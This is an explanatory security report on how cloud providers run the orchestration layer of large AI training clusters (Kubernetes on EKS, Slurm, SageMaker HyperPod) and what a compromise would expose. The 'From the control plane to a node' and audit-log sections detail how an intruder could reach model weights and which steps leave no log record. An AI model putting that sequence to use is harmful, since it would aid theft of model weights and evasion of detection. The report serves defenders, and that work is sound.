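# Provider-operated orchestration of large AI training clusters: what a compromise would expose

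## What a cluster's orchestration layer does and who runs it

Cluster orchestration is the automatic management of many connected computers as one system. The software assigns programs to machines, restarts programs that fail, replaces machines that break and connects the machines to storage. Developers of large AI models need it because a single training run can occupy thousands of machines for weeks, far too many for staff to manage by hand. The two main orchestration programs are Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014 and which spread through the cloud industry, and Slurm, an older scheduler from scientific supercomputing.

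Many developers rent their machines from a cloud provider, which often runs or supplies the orchestration software as well. This software creates the cluster, schedules its jobs, repairs its machines and attaches its storage. Anyone who controls it can start programs on the machines and access the storage. The most valuable data there is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that encode its abilities.

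Each machine in a cluster is a node, usually a server with several AI chips. In a dedicated cluster, all the nodes serve one customer. The provider's other customers, or tenants, don't run programs on those nodes, but the services that manage those nodes may also manage the other tenants' nodes.

### One training job, from submission to checkpoint

To train a language model on 1,000 nodes of a Kubernetes cluster, a team packs its code and the libraries it needs into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on any node. The team then writes a job description that names the container, the number of nodes, the storage and any passwords or keys the job requires. It sends this description to the API server, the entrance to the control plane, which is the set of programs that hold the cluster's desired state and tell its machines what to run. The API server checks the sender's identity and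 permissions and writes the job into etcd, the database that records everything in the cluster. *Under the hood* (Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, 2025), an account of the largest clusters at Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls the API server and etcd the heart of the cluster.

Controllers, programs that compare the desired state with the actual one and correct the difference, now divide the job into pods. A pod is one container, or a few that belong together, on one node. The scheduler chooses a node for each pod. The standard Kubernetes scheduler handles pods one at a time, and Jeedigunta and colleagues measured up to 500 a second on a cluster of 100,000 nodes. At that rate, placing one pod on every node would take a little over three minutes. The processes in a training job work in step, so a single missing node can hold up all the others. Some customers therefore bring their own scheduler,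 which places a whole job at once or not at all.

Every node runs a node agent, which in Kubernetes is the kubelet. It watches the API server for pods assigned to its node, downloads their containers and starts them. The kubelet normally has full administrative power over its machine, and it runs whatever the API server lists.

The training code needs credentials too. Kubernetes stores secrets, such as passwords and keys, in etcd, and the kubelet gives each container the ones named in its job description. To use the provider's other services, the code needs a cloud identity, an account for a program rather than a person. A helper program on the node supplies temporary credentials for that identity, which let the code read, for example, the store that holds the training data. The code reads data and writes checkpoints through a storage mount, which makes remote storage appear as an ordinary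 folder on the node.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training so that the run can resume from it. It contains the model's weights at that moment. The orchestration software assigns the node, identity and storage mount, and any program that has all three can read the weights, even if the orchestration software never opens the file.

The orchestration layer also replaces nodes that fail. In a test by Jeedigunta and colleagues, monitoring agents detected 1,000 degraded nodes and an automatic service replaced them all within five minutes. A real job would then load its last checkpoint and continue. The engineers also changed the machine image (the operating system and drivers from which a node starts) on all 100,000 nodes in about four hours. This is routine maintenance for an operator, but an intruder with the same controls could use it to put altered software on every machine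 in the cluster in about the same time.

In Kubernetes, the fullest form of this control is cluster administrator rights, which let the holder read and change everything in a cluster, including what runs on each node. The holder can read the stored secrets, start a container on any node and attach the checkpoint storage to that container.

### The same parts in Slurm

Slurm does the same work with fewer components. Its central program, the controller, accepts jobs and assigns them to nodes, so it serves as both the API server and the scheduler.

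| Task | Kubernetes | Slurm |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a job | API server | Slurm controller (slurmctld) |
| Keep the cluster's state | etcd | The controller's own state files, plus an accounting database |
| Choose nodes | Scheduler | Slurm controller |
| Start the work on a node | kubelet | slurmd |
| Package the code | Containers | Ordinary programs, with containers as an option |
| Store secrets | Secrets in etcd | No general store; users often keep keys in files |
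| Attach storage | A mount for each job | A shared file system, usually present on every node |
| Replace broken nodes | Controllers and add-ons | Health checks and scripts that start new machines |

The difference in storage matters most for security. On a typical Slurm cluster, the shared file system is already available when a job starts, and file permissions control who can read a checkpoint. An intruder with administrator access to one node can often bypass these permissions. The controller and nodes usually authenticate each other with a single shared key.

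*AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons et al., 2025), a paper on public computing centres for AI, lists the lack of isolation between tenants as one weakness of supercomputers, where users reach the hardware directly through Slurm's job queue. Even on a dedicated cluster, which has only one tenant, this weakness means that an intruder who has taken over one researcher's account meets fewer internal barriers.

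### Three ways to divide the work

In managed Kubernetes, the control plane runs in the provider's own account and the customer never logs in to its machines. Aleinikov (2026), in *Managed Kubernetes*, a cloud engineer's comparison of the three largest services (Amazon EKS, Microsoft's AKS and Google's GKE), found that all three providers run and patch the API server and etcd and keep customers away from them. The services differ in how they manage nodes. With one common EKS option, the customer decides when nodes get a new machine image, whereas AKS nodes receive operating system patches automatically. Microsoft is also responsible for every system component in a reserved part of the cluster. It backs up etcd every 30 minutes for its own disaster planning, but customers cannot retrieve those backups on demand. The provider manages the most in EKS Auto Mode, where AWS takes over the machines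 and the add-ons as well, according to Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a conference talk. When a provider's service must act in the customer's account, for instance to start a node, it uses a service role, which is a cloud identity with fixed permissions.

Provider software can also run inside the customer's account. The customer rents a virtual machine and installs the provider's cluster manager on it, which then creates the nodes and sets up Slurm or another scheduler. Microsoft's Azure CycleCloud works this way. Microsoft's staff do not operate the installation, so they have no routine reason to access it. But Microsoft writes the code and releases the updates, and the program needs a cloud identity with permission to create and delete machines in the customer's account.

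Alternatively, the customer can rent bare machines and run the control plane itself. The provider keeps the building, the hardware and usually the network, but has no standing rights inside the cluster. The customer gains independence, but has more work to do and is responsible for its own mistakes. A report on protecting model weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites hundreds of organisations, including the carmaker Tesla, that left the administration consoles of their Kubernetes clusters open to the internet without a password.

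### Dedicated nodes under shared services

Dedicated nodes keep other tenants' programs away from a developer's chips and memory, but the developer still shares the provider's management services with other customers. Jeedigunta and colleagues describe a management plane outside the cluster, whose services continually secure, scale and update all of AWS's Kubernetes clusters. In Kazuya's transcript, an AWS engineering leader says there are tens of millions of these clusters. A developer with 10,000 dedicated nodes depends on the same management services as a company with three. The developer's nodes may also fetch containers from the provider's registry, get credentials from its identity service and save checkpoints in its storage.

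The largest clusters depend on even more of the provider's internal software. AWS now uses journal, a system it has built for its own use over more than a decade, in place of the part of etcd that keeps its copies in agreement. In *65,000 nodes and counting*, Bradstock and Różacki (2024) announced that Google was moving from etcd to a new store based on Spanner, its distributed database. Both companies made the change for speed and reliability, but it means customers cannot install or inspect the software that holds the record of what every node should run.

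A fault in one of these shared services could therefore affect a dedicated node even if no other tenant's program has ever run on it.

### Routes into the managed layer

An intruder might get in through a software flaw, stolen credentials, the provider's staff, another tenant or the provider's update pipeline, and real attacks often combine several of these.

A flaw in a provider's service can give an outsider the provider's powers. One of RAND's real-world examples is ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed attackers to take over customers' accounts remotely. An attacker with stolen credentials does not need a flaw, because the service treats the attacker as the rightful user. These credentials may belong to the customer or the provider. RAND mentions dozens of AWS administrator keys that companies and universities had left in public software packages. In the Storm-0558 attack,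 intruders obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens for Outlook, and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations.

Provider staff and contractors may misuse the access that their work requires, for money, under threat or out of conviction. Several experts told RAND that even systems with many layers of defence keep some "break glass" access for emergencies, administration or legal demands, and that this access bypasses many of the other defences. Outsiders can also exploit a contractor's access. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, a company that handles logins for other firms, through an outside vendor, and from there reached 366 of Okta's customers.

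Another tenant may break the isolation between customers. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data, possibly including model weights, that another had left in the memory of the same AI chip. Dedicated nodes prevent this type of attack because no other customer shares the chip, but they do not stop a tenant from attacking the shared management services.

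An attacker inside the provider's update pipeline could alter an update, and the cluster would install it without the attacker having to break in. The SolarWinds attackers hid their code in updates to a widely used network management program, and their victims included Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. Automatic patching of nodes and control planes makes this kind of attack easier. It is also the best defence against known flaws, so a customer who turns it off reduces the risk from malicious updates but is more exposed to attacks on those flaws.

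How much each route to a compromise matters depends on how the provider and customer divide the work. Provider staff and shared services matter most where the provider runs the control plane. A customer who hosts the provider's software is still exposed to risks from its flaws and updates. On bare machines, the customer's own administrators are the more likely weak point, though the cluster still depends on the provider's hardware and network.

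### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Weights are a particular concern because stealing them would let a thief use a model without paying to train it. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. Besides the weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough chips to run it. Running it would cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer's safeguards and monitoring would not apply to the stolen copy.

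RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, from password guessing to a military takeover of the data centre. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, looked for real cases of each method, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. None of the 38 has the cloud provider in its name. ChaosDB and Storm-0558 appear under supply chain attacks, in an entry for services and equipment that an organisation uses, which also covers printers, chat software and the wiring in the walls.

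That classification is defensible, but it understates the position of a provider that runs the control plane. A hacked printer gives an attacker a route to other systems, while a control plane already has the right to run code on every node. Other entries in the inventory cover parts of the problem, including vendors with access to information and less secure copies of sensitive data, for which RAND specifically mentions checkpoints left over from training. The experts largely agreed about how feasible ordinary hacking is but disagreed widely about supply chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders, so the estimates for routes through a provider are among the least certain.

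The report's other tool is a scale of five security levels, each of which names the attackers that a system should withstand.

| Level | What the system can likely withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders |
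| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, as far as anyone could plausibly claim |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up. If a provider's employees count as insiders, as they surely should when the provider runs the control plane, then a cluster that one of them could enter undetected falls short of SL3, however well it resists outsiders.

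The cloud provisions also change at SL3. SL1 and SL2 allow standard cloud services and count the provider's guarded data centres as a protection. SL3 calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, machines not shared with other organisations, and no access to the weights by third-party services. That last condition is hard to reconcile with a control plane run by a third party.

The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. The control plane's whole database is far smaller, at 32 gigabytes for 100,000 nodes in the AWS test. An intruder could copy it with much less risk of discovery and search it for keys to use later.

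### What frontier developers use

OpenAI is the best-known Kubernetes user among AI developers and the hardest to classify by who runs its orchestration layer. According to CNCF's *OpenAI*, a case study from the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, the company began running Kubernetes on AWS in 2016 and moved to Azure in early 2017, while also using its own data centres. An early company post, quoted in Changelog's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 Nodes*, describes several clusters that OpenAI operated itself, the largest on Azure virtual machines. For its biggest jobs at the time, OpenAI bypassed Kubernetes and managed rented machines directly.

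OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives more detail about protection. The company built its research systems on Microsoft's Azure, using Kubernetes for orchestration and Entra ID for identity. Access to storage that held weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time, and the network blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. The post doesn't specify whether Microsoft or OpenAI ran the control plane. These controls limit what researchers, stolen staff accounts and malicious jobs can do, but several of them rely on the provider's services for enforcement.

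Much has changed since then. OpenAI's undated job advertisement for a *Principal Security Engineer* describes infrastructure across several clouds, with duties ranging from hardware and firmware to Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* says the company developed and maintained its first three generations of supercomputers with partners, before its Stargate data centre programme. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced permanent privileges, but it did not name the operator of its control planes. The public record therefore shows OpenAI running Kubernetes on a provider's machines, but does not establish that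 a provider operates Kubernetes on its behalf.

The record is much clearer for Anthropic. When Google raised the limit for a GKE cluster to 65,000 nodes, Bradstock and Różacki quoted Anthropic's head of compute, James Bradbury, on the scale Anthropic needed. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* confirms the wider relationship (TPUs are Google's AI chips). ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the two companies also built a way to regroup chips on GKE, which reduced the time to recover from failures from hours to two to five minutes.

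In April 2026, Google announced the GKE hypercluster, in which one control plane manages a million chips on 256,000 nodes across several regions (Bradstock and Singh, 2026, *What's new in GKE at Next '26*). According to Google Cloud's *GKE hypercluster*, a conference programme entry, Anthropic helped design it. Because one control plane manages what would otherwise be separate clusters, a compromise would do more damage. Google pairs the hypercluster with a hardware enclave meant to hide weights from cloud providers and platform administrators, which suggests that ordinary managed Kubernetes does not already keep Google's administrators out.

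AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* also names Anthropic, reporting that it runs its Claude models on some of the largest EKS clusters in production. A 100,000-node cluster can hold 1.6 million of Amazon's Trainium chips or 800,000 Nvidia chips. According to *EKS Scalability best practices*, AWS offers clusters of that size only to customers it selects. Anthropic supplies some of the orchestration itself, including a job scheduler that Kazuya calls Cartographer, but the scheduler's decisions take effect through an API server that AWS operates. Amazon's own Nova models also depend on EKS and on SageMaker HyperPod, a service that monitors the health of nodes and recovers training runs after a failure.

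## Amazon EKS and the review of its claim that staff cannot reach customer data

AWS operates the control plane of every EKS cluster, including those that run Anthropic's Claude models, but says its staff have no technical means to read customers' data there. In 2025 it hired a security firm to check the design behind that claim.

### Where the control plane runs and how it reaches the nodes

Each EKS cluster has its own control plane. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS architecture*, it includes at least two API servers and three copies of etcd, spread over three zones in one region. These run on virtual machines that serve only that cluster, in a private network under AWS's own account. A tenant who broke into its own cluster's control plane would therefore still be outside everyone else's, but AWS manages all the control planes through shared services.

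The nodes are in the customer's account and private network. To connect the two sides, EKS places virtual network cards in the customer's network. AWS owns these cards, but they use addresses from that network.

The API server uses this connection to answer the kubelets' requests for work, and can also use it to call a kubelet, for instance to fetch a container's logs or run a command inside it. AWS's *Configuring control plane egress routing* lists calls to the kubelet among the control plane's normal traffic. Every EKS cluster therefore has a working path from machines that AWS runs to the nodes that hold the model.

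### How EKS encrypts etcd

AWS encrypts the disks that hold etcd, and the API server adds envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. Envelope encryption was optional until March 2025, when AWS made it the default for clusters on Kubernetes 1.28 or later (*Amazon EKS now envelope encrypts all Kubernetes API data by default*, 2025).

AWS's *Default envelope encryption for all Kubernetes API Data* explains how the encryption works. When an API server starts, it generates a secret seed and has AWS's key service encrypt it under a root key. The API server keeps the seed in memory and derives a new key from it for each object, such as a password or a job description. It encrypts the object with that key before sending it to etcd. AWS owns the root key by default. The customer can substitute a customer-managed key, which stays in AWS's key service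 but whose use the customer controls.

A thief who copies the database or one of its backups gets only encrypted data. However, the API server decrypts each object before returning it, so someone who can send authorised requests receives readable data. Backup programs depend on this, and an intruder with cluster administrator rights could use it too.

A customer who suspects an intruder in the control plane also cannot count on a customer-managed key to shut the intruder out quickly. If the customer disables the key, a running API server continues to work with the seed in its memory, and the cluster fails only when that server restarts. AWS strongly recommends re-enabling the key within 30 days, and deleting it makes the cluster unrecoverable.

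AWS relies on Nitro, the hardware and software that its virtual machines run on, to protect the seed and the decrypted objects in memory. AWS designed Nitro to prevent any person or outside system from reading a virtual machine's memory. That protects the API server from the staff who run the physical computer, but not from a flaw in the API server itself.

None of this encryption covers the nodes or the disks attached to them. Checkpoints need separate protection.

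### What Auto Mode adds

Auto Mode extends AWS's management from the control plane to the nodes, according to AWS's *Security Overview of Amazon EKS Auto Mode* (2025). The nodes remain in the customer's account, but the customer gives up much of its control over them. Even the root user, the most powerful identity in the account, cannot detach a node's network card or change its cloud identity, according to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*. AWS says Auto Mode gives EKS no new permissions over the nodes, because EKS still acts through the service roles that every EKS cluster has.

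The nodes start from an image that AWS builds on Bottlerocket, its stripped-down version of Linux for containers. Bottlerocket checks its core files for tampering and does not offer remote login. It also uses SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts which files and processes each program can access, to separate most ordinary pods from one another and from the node. This would make it hard for a container that broke out of its isolation to interfere with its neighbours. Few research teams would configure thousands of machines this carefully by hand.

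AWS also decides what the nodes run. It releases each new image to a small group of clusters, watches for problems and then widens the release in stages, by default no more than once a week. AWS replaces every node within 21 days, even if this interrupts the customer's work. A two-month training run would therefore go through at least two complete changes of machines, and each new machine would start from the image AWS was supplying at the time. A malicious image that passed AWS's tests would reach the nodes in the same way, though the staged release gives AWS a chance to catch it before it spreads.

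AWS runs the programs that add Auto Mode nodes, attach their storage and set up their network. Customers used to have less insight into this work. Since February 2026 they have been able to receive logs from these programs, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS Auto Mode Announces Enhanced Logging for its Managed Kubernetes Capabilities* (2026).

### AWS's eight claims

AWS calls its position "zero operator access", AWS's name for a design that keeps its own employees away from customer data. Much of it depends on a set of internal administrative interfaces, through which staff diagnose and repair control planes without logging in to them. In plain words, AWS makes these claims:

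1. Staff have no technical way to open an interactive session on a control plane machine.
2. Staff have no technical way to read, copy, extract or change customer content on such a machine.
3. The internal interfaces for managing the control plane cannot access customer content on the nodes.
4. Any change to those interfaces requires review and approval by more than one person.
5. Staff cannot access customer content in backups of etcd, and no employee can access the unencrypted keys that protect the database.
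6. Staff can contact a cluster's API server only through the internal interfaces, which give no access to customer content. The customer can see everything staff do there by turning on audit logs.
7. The internal interfaces always check who is calling and what that person may do, and AWS logs and audits every operation.
8. Control plane machines run only tested software from a trusted deployment pipeline, and no employee can install software by another route.

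These claims describe what staff are technically able to do, so they are stronger than a promise about how staff will behave. They cover the control plane much more fully than the nodes. For example, the eighth claim concerns software on control plane machines, but no corresponding claim covers the images that Auto Mode installs on nodes.

### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in the second quarter of 2025. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025) describes the firm's six-week examination of whether the design of EKS supported the eight claims. The reviewers interviewed senior members of the EKS team, watched demonstrations over shared screens and read internal documents, which AWS kept on its own system and did not let them copy. AWS also showed them evidence that it restricts access to its security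 logs and that staff can access the interfaces only while on call.

Natesan and Leadbeater marked all eight claims as confirmed and found no gap in the architecture that would directly undermine any of them. Staff can reach the control plane only through the internal interfaces, which accept only commands on an allowlist. The allowlist fixes which actions are permitted and what details staff may supply with each. The reviewers found no way for staff to open a command line on a control plane machine or run a command of their own choosing. They also found no emergency procedure that bypasses the normal controls, which contrasts with the "break glass" access that experts described to RAND.

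The confirmation applies only to the design. Natesan and Leadbeater did no hands-on testing and did not examine individual components in depth. They state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the working system matches the design. Their findings also do not cover changes made to EKS after the review.

The review confirmed that staff cannot access content on the nodes on the grounds that they can run only the commands on the allowlist. But the code that enforces the allowlist, including the commands themselves, was outside the review's scope. The review therefore could not have found a badly chosen command or a flaw in how the code checks the details that staff supply, either of which could give an employee more power than the design intends.

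Natesan and Leadbeater examined the deployment pipeline only where it bore on the claims, and a detailed review of its architecture was out of scope. They confirmed that changes to the internal interfaces need approval from several people. The review did not determine how hard it would be to bypass that approval by taking over the pipeline's own machines or by corrupting a component that AWS obtains from elsewhere.

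The reviewers considered only threats from AWS personnel. They gave as an example of what they excluded the automated service accounts that can access control planes and nodes, and who holds those accounts' credentials. This is a large exclusion in a service that depends on automation. A program that repairs control planes needs standing permissions of its own, and an intruder who stole its credentials would not have to go through the interfaces built for staff.

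The claims also cover less information than a customer might assume. "Customer Content" means the software and data that a customer transfers to AWS, and the results of processing them. It excludes account information and anything in resource names, tags, access rules, permissions and similar settings. Staff have controlled access to this excluded information because they need it to diagnose faults. AWS recommends keeping confidential details out of these fields, but the names engineers choose could still reveal a model's code name or a cluster's purpose. The permissions could show an intruder which identity can read the checkpoints.

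### What the design achieves

Even with these limits, the design deals with some of the most realistic dangers to a customer. In many organisations, an administrator can log in to a server and run anything, and so can an attacker who bribes that administrator or steals the right password. An attacker who took over an EKS operator's account could run only a short list of commands, and only while the operator was on call. AWS would log each command, and changing the list would require approval from at least one other person.

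A developer that runs its own Kubernetes control plane must build equivalent safeguards itself. Its administrators usually start with full access, and the many unprotected Kubernetes consoles that RAND cites show that organisations often get even the basics wrong. AWS can spread the cost of separate control planes, restricted interfaces and staged releases over millions of clusters. For most customers, moving to EKS probably reduces the risk from individual administrators.

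The design also affects whether a cluster could reach RAND's SL3, the first level that covers insiders. If AWS has built EKS as Natesan and Leadbeater describe it, no single employee can enter a control plane undetected. Two employees acting together, or an intelligence service with months to work on the pipeline, would be harder to defend against, and six weeks of interviews and document review cannot show how well EKS would resist them.

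### From the control plane to a node

The eight claims about AWS staff's access to customer data hardly cover what an attacker who had taken over the control plane could order the nodes to do. Such an attacker might have exploited a flaw in the API server, stolen the credentials of an automated service or corrupted an update. The API server must be able to start containers on the nodes to do its job. The allowlist restricts the staff who manage the API server but does not remove this ability.

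An attacker with cluster administrator rights could use the API server to request a new container with administrative powers on the node and access to the node's file system. Both are normal Kubernetes options that storage and monitoring programs often need. AWS's *Workloads* confirms that Auto Mode accepts them.

The customer may have installed a policy program, such as Kyverno or OPA Gatekeeper, that rejects such requests. These programs work only if the API server sends requests to them for checking, and an attacker with cluster administrator rights can remove the rule that makes it do so. An attacker who can write directly to etcd doesn't need to remove the rule. According to the Kubernetes documentation, changes written to etcd skip these checks and can create new workloads in the cluster.

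The kubelet on the chosen node then starts the container, just as it would a researcher's. On an ordinary Linux node, the attacker's container can read other containers' files and the memory of their processes. If the node has mounted the checkpoint storage, the container can also read the weights from there. A folder of checkpoints can contain all the weights, whereas one node's memory may hold only a fraction of them because large training runs divide a model among many chips. Some forms of confidential computing, which uses hardware to encrypt memory in use, can hide a job's memory even from its own node's administrator.

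The node also holds credentials. AWS's *Data encryption and secrets management* warns that the node's kubelet can read every secret mounted on the node. According to AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS*, a process that escapes its container may find the tokens that identify other programs to Kubernetes, and can exchange some of them for AWS credentials. With the right identity, the attacker could request checkpoints from the storage service that this node had never opened.

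Auto Mode makes the last part of this sequence harder but does not prevent it. The nodes do not allow remote login, but AWS's troubleshooting guide shows customers how to inspect a node by starting a debugging container with administrator-level settings through the Kubernetes API. From there they can enter the node's view of its file system and read the kubelet's logs. An attacker in the control plane could make the same request. SELinux and the read-only system files would still apply, so the attacker could not freely alter the operating system and might not see everything on the node.

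The attacker may not need a new container. The API server can have the kubelet run a command in an existing container, and the training container already has the right identity, the storage mount and part of the model in memory. An attacker on the control plane machine who could use the API server's credentials might send this request directly to the kubelet. The same kind of control plane directs the nodes that SageMaker HyperPod supplies to an EKS cluster, so the problem isn't specific to Auto Mode.

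### What the customer's audit log would show

An EKS customer can have the control plane send a record of API server requests to the customer's own AWS account. AWS's *Auditing and logging* (2026) gives the rules for what EKS records. The table below applies those rules, and the Kubernetes project's warnings about requests that bypass the API server, to the steps above.

| Attacker's step | Record in the Kubernetes audit log |
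|---|---|
| Remove a policy rule through the API server | Full request and response |
| Create a container through the API server | Full request and response, including the powers it asks for |
| Read a stored secret through the API server | Who asked and for which secret, but not its contents |
| Run a command in an existing container through the API server | The request, but not what the command then reads |
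| Send a command directly to the kubelet | None |
| Read or change etcd directly | None |
| Read files or memory from inside the new container | None |
| Use stolen credentials to read stored checkpoints | None |

The log is most useful against an intruder who has stolen a customer's administrator account, because that intruder has to go through the API server. On a training cluster, requests to create a container with access to the node's file system should be rare enough to justify an immediate alarm. Investigators could use the log to decide where to start looking, though it would not record what the intruder copied.

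The customer must look for the use of stolen credentials in CloudTrail, the log of calls to AWS services. When a pod calls AWS under a cloud identity linked to its Kubernetes account, the log entry can include the Kubernetes account's name. CloudTrail records each read of a stored file only if the customer turns on an additional setting, and without it the customer may never learn which checkpoints were stolen.

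The audit log can also help customers monitor AWS. EKS creates two user identities in each cluster, one to set up the cluster and one, named for support engineers, to manage it. Neither appears in the cluster's visible configuration, but AWS's *Default Amazon EKS created Kubernetes roles and users* says both show up in the audit logs. A developer could set an alarm for any use of the support identity and ask AWS to explain it.

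All of this depends on the customer turning on the log, which EKS leaves off by default. AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs* also describes delivery as "best effort", normally within a few minutes. More fundamentally, the control plane produces the record itself, so an attacker who had taken over the API server could suppress or falsify later entries before they were sent. The attacker could not change or delete entries already in the customer's account without rights there too, so the best evidence may come from the first minutes of an intrusion.

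For separate monitoring on the nodes, AWS recommends its GuardDuty service or a comparable product, which can detect a program breaking out of a container or gaining new privileges. An attacker with administrator privileges on the node might disable this software, but to avoid detection would have to do so before it reported anything.

### Sending control plane traffic through the customer's network

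In June 2026 AWS gave customers more control over the connections that an EKS control plane makes. The API server sometimes calls outside programs, for example to check a request with a policy service or a user's identity with a company's login system. By default these calls leave through AWS's network. *Amazon EKS now supports control plane egress through your VPC* describes the new option, which routes them through the customer's private network, where the customer's firewalls can block them and its network logs can record them.

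Regulated customers had asked to route the API server's traffic through their own firewalls, which also helps against an intruder. The API server sends details of a request to the policy service that checks it. An attacker with cluster administrator rights could register an outside address as a policy service and receive a stream of information about the cluster. If the traffic passes through the customer's firewall, the customer can block traffic to any address it has not approved.

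The option costs nothing extra, and AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports customer-routed control plane egress* (2026) notes that an organisation can require it for all its clusters. A cluster that switches to it cannot switch back. Other providers had already dealt with the problem. According to Cloud Native Now's *AWS Stretches Elastic Kubernetes Service to Full Private Networking*, Azure places its API server's connection points inside the customer's network, and Google gives clusters it designates as private no public route out.

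A lot of traffic stays on AWS's own path, including communication with etcd, audit log delivery and calls to EKS's internal services. An attacker who controlled the whole control plane machine, rather than just the API server, might be able to use that path.

The option also leaves the control plane's authority over the nodes intact. Calls from the API server to the kubelets cross the customer's network but do not pass through the firewall or gateway that handles outgoing traffic. The customer's basic network rules do apply to these calls, so a customer could in principle block them, but would lose container logs and remote commands. Even then, the nodes would still contact the API server for work and start any container it assigned.

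## SageMaker HyperPod: a service that builds and replaces the nodes

An EKS control plane assigns work to nodes, but something else must supply the nodes and keep them working. AWS sells a service for this, SageMaker HyperPod, which creates nodes, tests them, monitors them during a training run, and reboots or replaces the ones that fail. It works with either EKS or Slurm. AWS's *Introducing Amazon EKS support in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* lists Thomson Reuters, Perplexity AI and Hugging Face among HyperPod's users.

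Large training runs need such a service because hardware fails often. AWS gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B model, which trained on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. Unexpected failures interrupted that run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Of those interruptions, 78% had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause.

### How HyperPod replaces a node

HyperPod relies on a health-monitoring agent, an AWS-supplied program that runs continuously on every node with AI chips. According to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod Resiliency Overview*, the agent reads the output of Nvidia's diagnostic tools, searches the operating system's log for hardware error codes and counts the chips. If it finds only seven chips on a node that should have eight, HyperPod reboots the node.

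When a fault on a Kubernetes cluster requires a new machine, HyperPod labels the node for replacement, and Kubernetes stops sending it work. HyperPod then starts another machine, which runs its setup, joins the cluster and goes through health checks. These can include a stress test of its chips and network connections. If the machine passes, HyperPod labels it as available. A job with automatic resume turned on waits for the new node and restarts from its last checkpoint.

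Nobody has to approve any of these steps. A customer can turn off automatic recovery so that the agent only labels faulty nodes, but AWS advises against this. The agent originally served EKS clusters, and AWS extended it to Slurm in September 2025 (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod announces health monitoring agent support for Slurm clusters*, 2025).

This automation keeps developers from losing a lot of computing time. It also adds and removes machines throughout a run, so a new node is not suspicious in itself.

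### Whose account the nodes are in

Each HyperPod cluster that uses Kubernetes pairs with exactly one EKS cluster, which provides the control plane. Ordinary EKS nodes belong to the customer's account, even in Auto Mode, but HyperPod nodes run in a private network that AWS manages and that, in AWS's words, "doesn't appear in the customer account". Cross-account virtual network cards connect the nodes to the control plane and to the customer's storage, logs and container registry. The control plane and the nodes are therefore both on AWS's side of the boundary, while the storage is in the customer's account.

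The Slurm form has no EKS cluster. The Slurm controller runs on one HyperPod node, researchers may log in through another, and the remaining nodes do the training. The customer administers Slurm, but the controller's node is in AWS's account, like the others.

AWS's *Prerequisites for using SageMaker HyperPod* (2026) requires EKS customers to supply their own private network for the nodes, but makes this optional for Slurm customers. If a Slurm customer doesn't supply one, the nodes connect only to a "platform VPC", a network that AWS runs. The customer's own firewalls and traffic logs would not cover those connections.

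Even a customer who supplies a network may not see all the traffic to its nodes. HyperPod writes a description of each Slurm cluster onto the cluster's machines. The sample description in AWS's *Base lifecycle scripts provided by HyperPod* lists two addresses for each machine, one labelled for the agent and one for the customer. The labels suggest that AWS's management traffic has its own connection to the node. If so, an attacker who had taken over HyperPod could send commands to a node without those commands crossing the customer's network.

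### Machine images

AWS builds the base image from which HyperPod nodes start. Since August 2025, customers have been able to add their own software to it, such as drivers or security monitoring, but AWS requires every custom image to start from one of its own (*Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports custom AMIs (Amazon Machine Images)*, 2025). Customers can inspect and modify the image but cannot replace it with an independently built operating system. Malicious code in the base image could therefore reach customers who build custom images as well as those who use AWS's unchanged.

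The customer's administrators decide when to install a new image on an existing cluster and can do so with a single request. AWS's *Cluster management with custom AMIs* warns that the image goes to every group of nodes unless the request names a particular one. With only the permission to make this request, an intruder could alter the software on the whole cluster.

Administrators also need permission to share custom images with other accounts, presumably because the nodes start in accounts that AWS owns. An intruder with this permission could share an image with an outside account and read any private code in it. AWS's example policy reduces the risk by allowing administrators to share only images that have a particular tag.

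### Setup scripts and the move to image-based setup

The image doesn't contain everything a particular cluster needs. HyperPod has traditionally added the rest with setup scripts, which the customer keeps in S3, AWS's file storage service. When a new node first starts, it downloads and runs the scripts. AWS's sample scripts start Slurm, create user accounts and mount the shared file system. They also install software, so they need administrator rights on the node.

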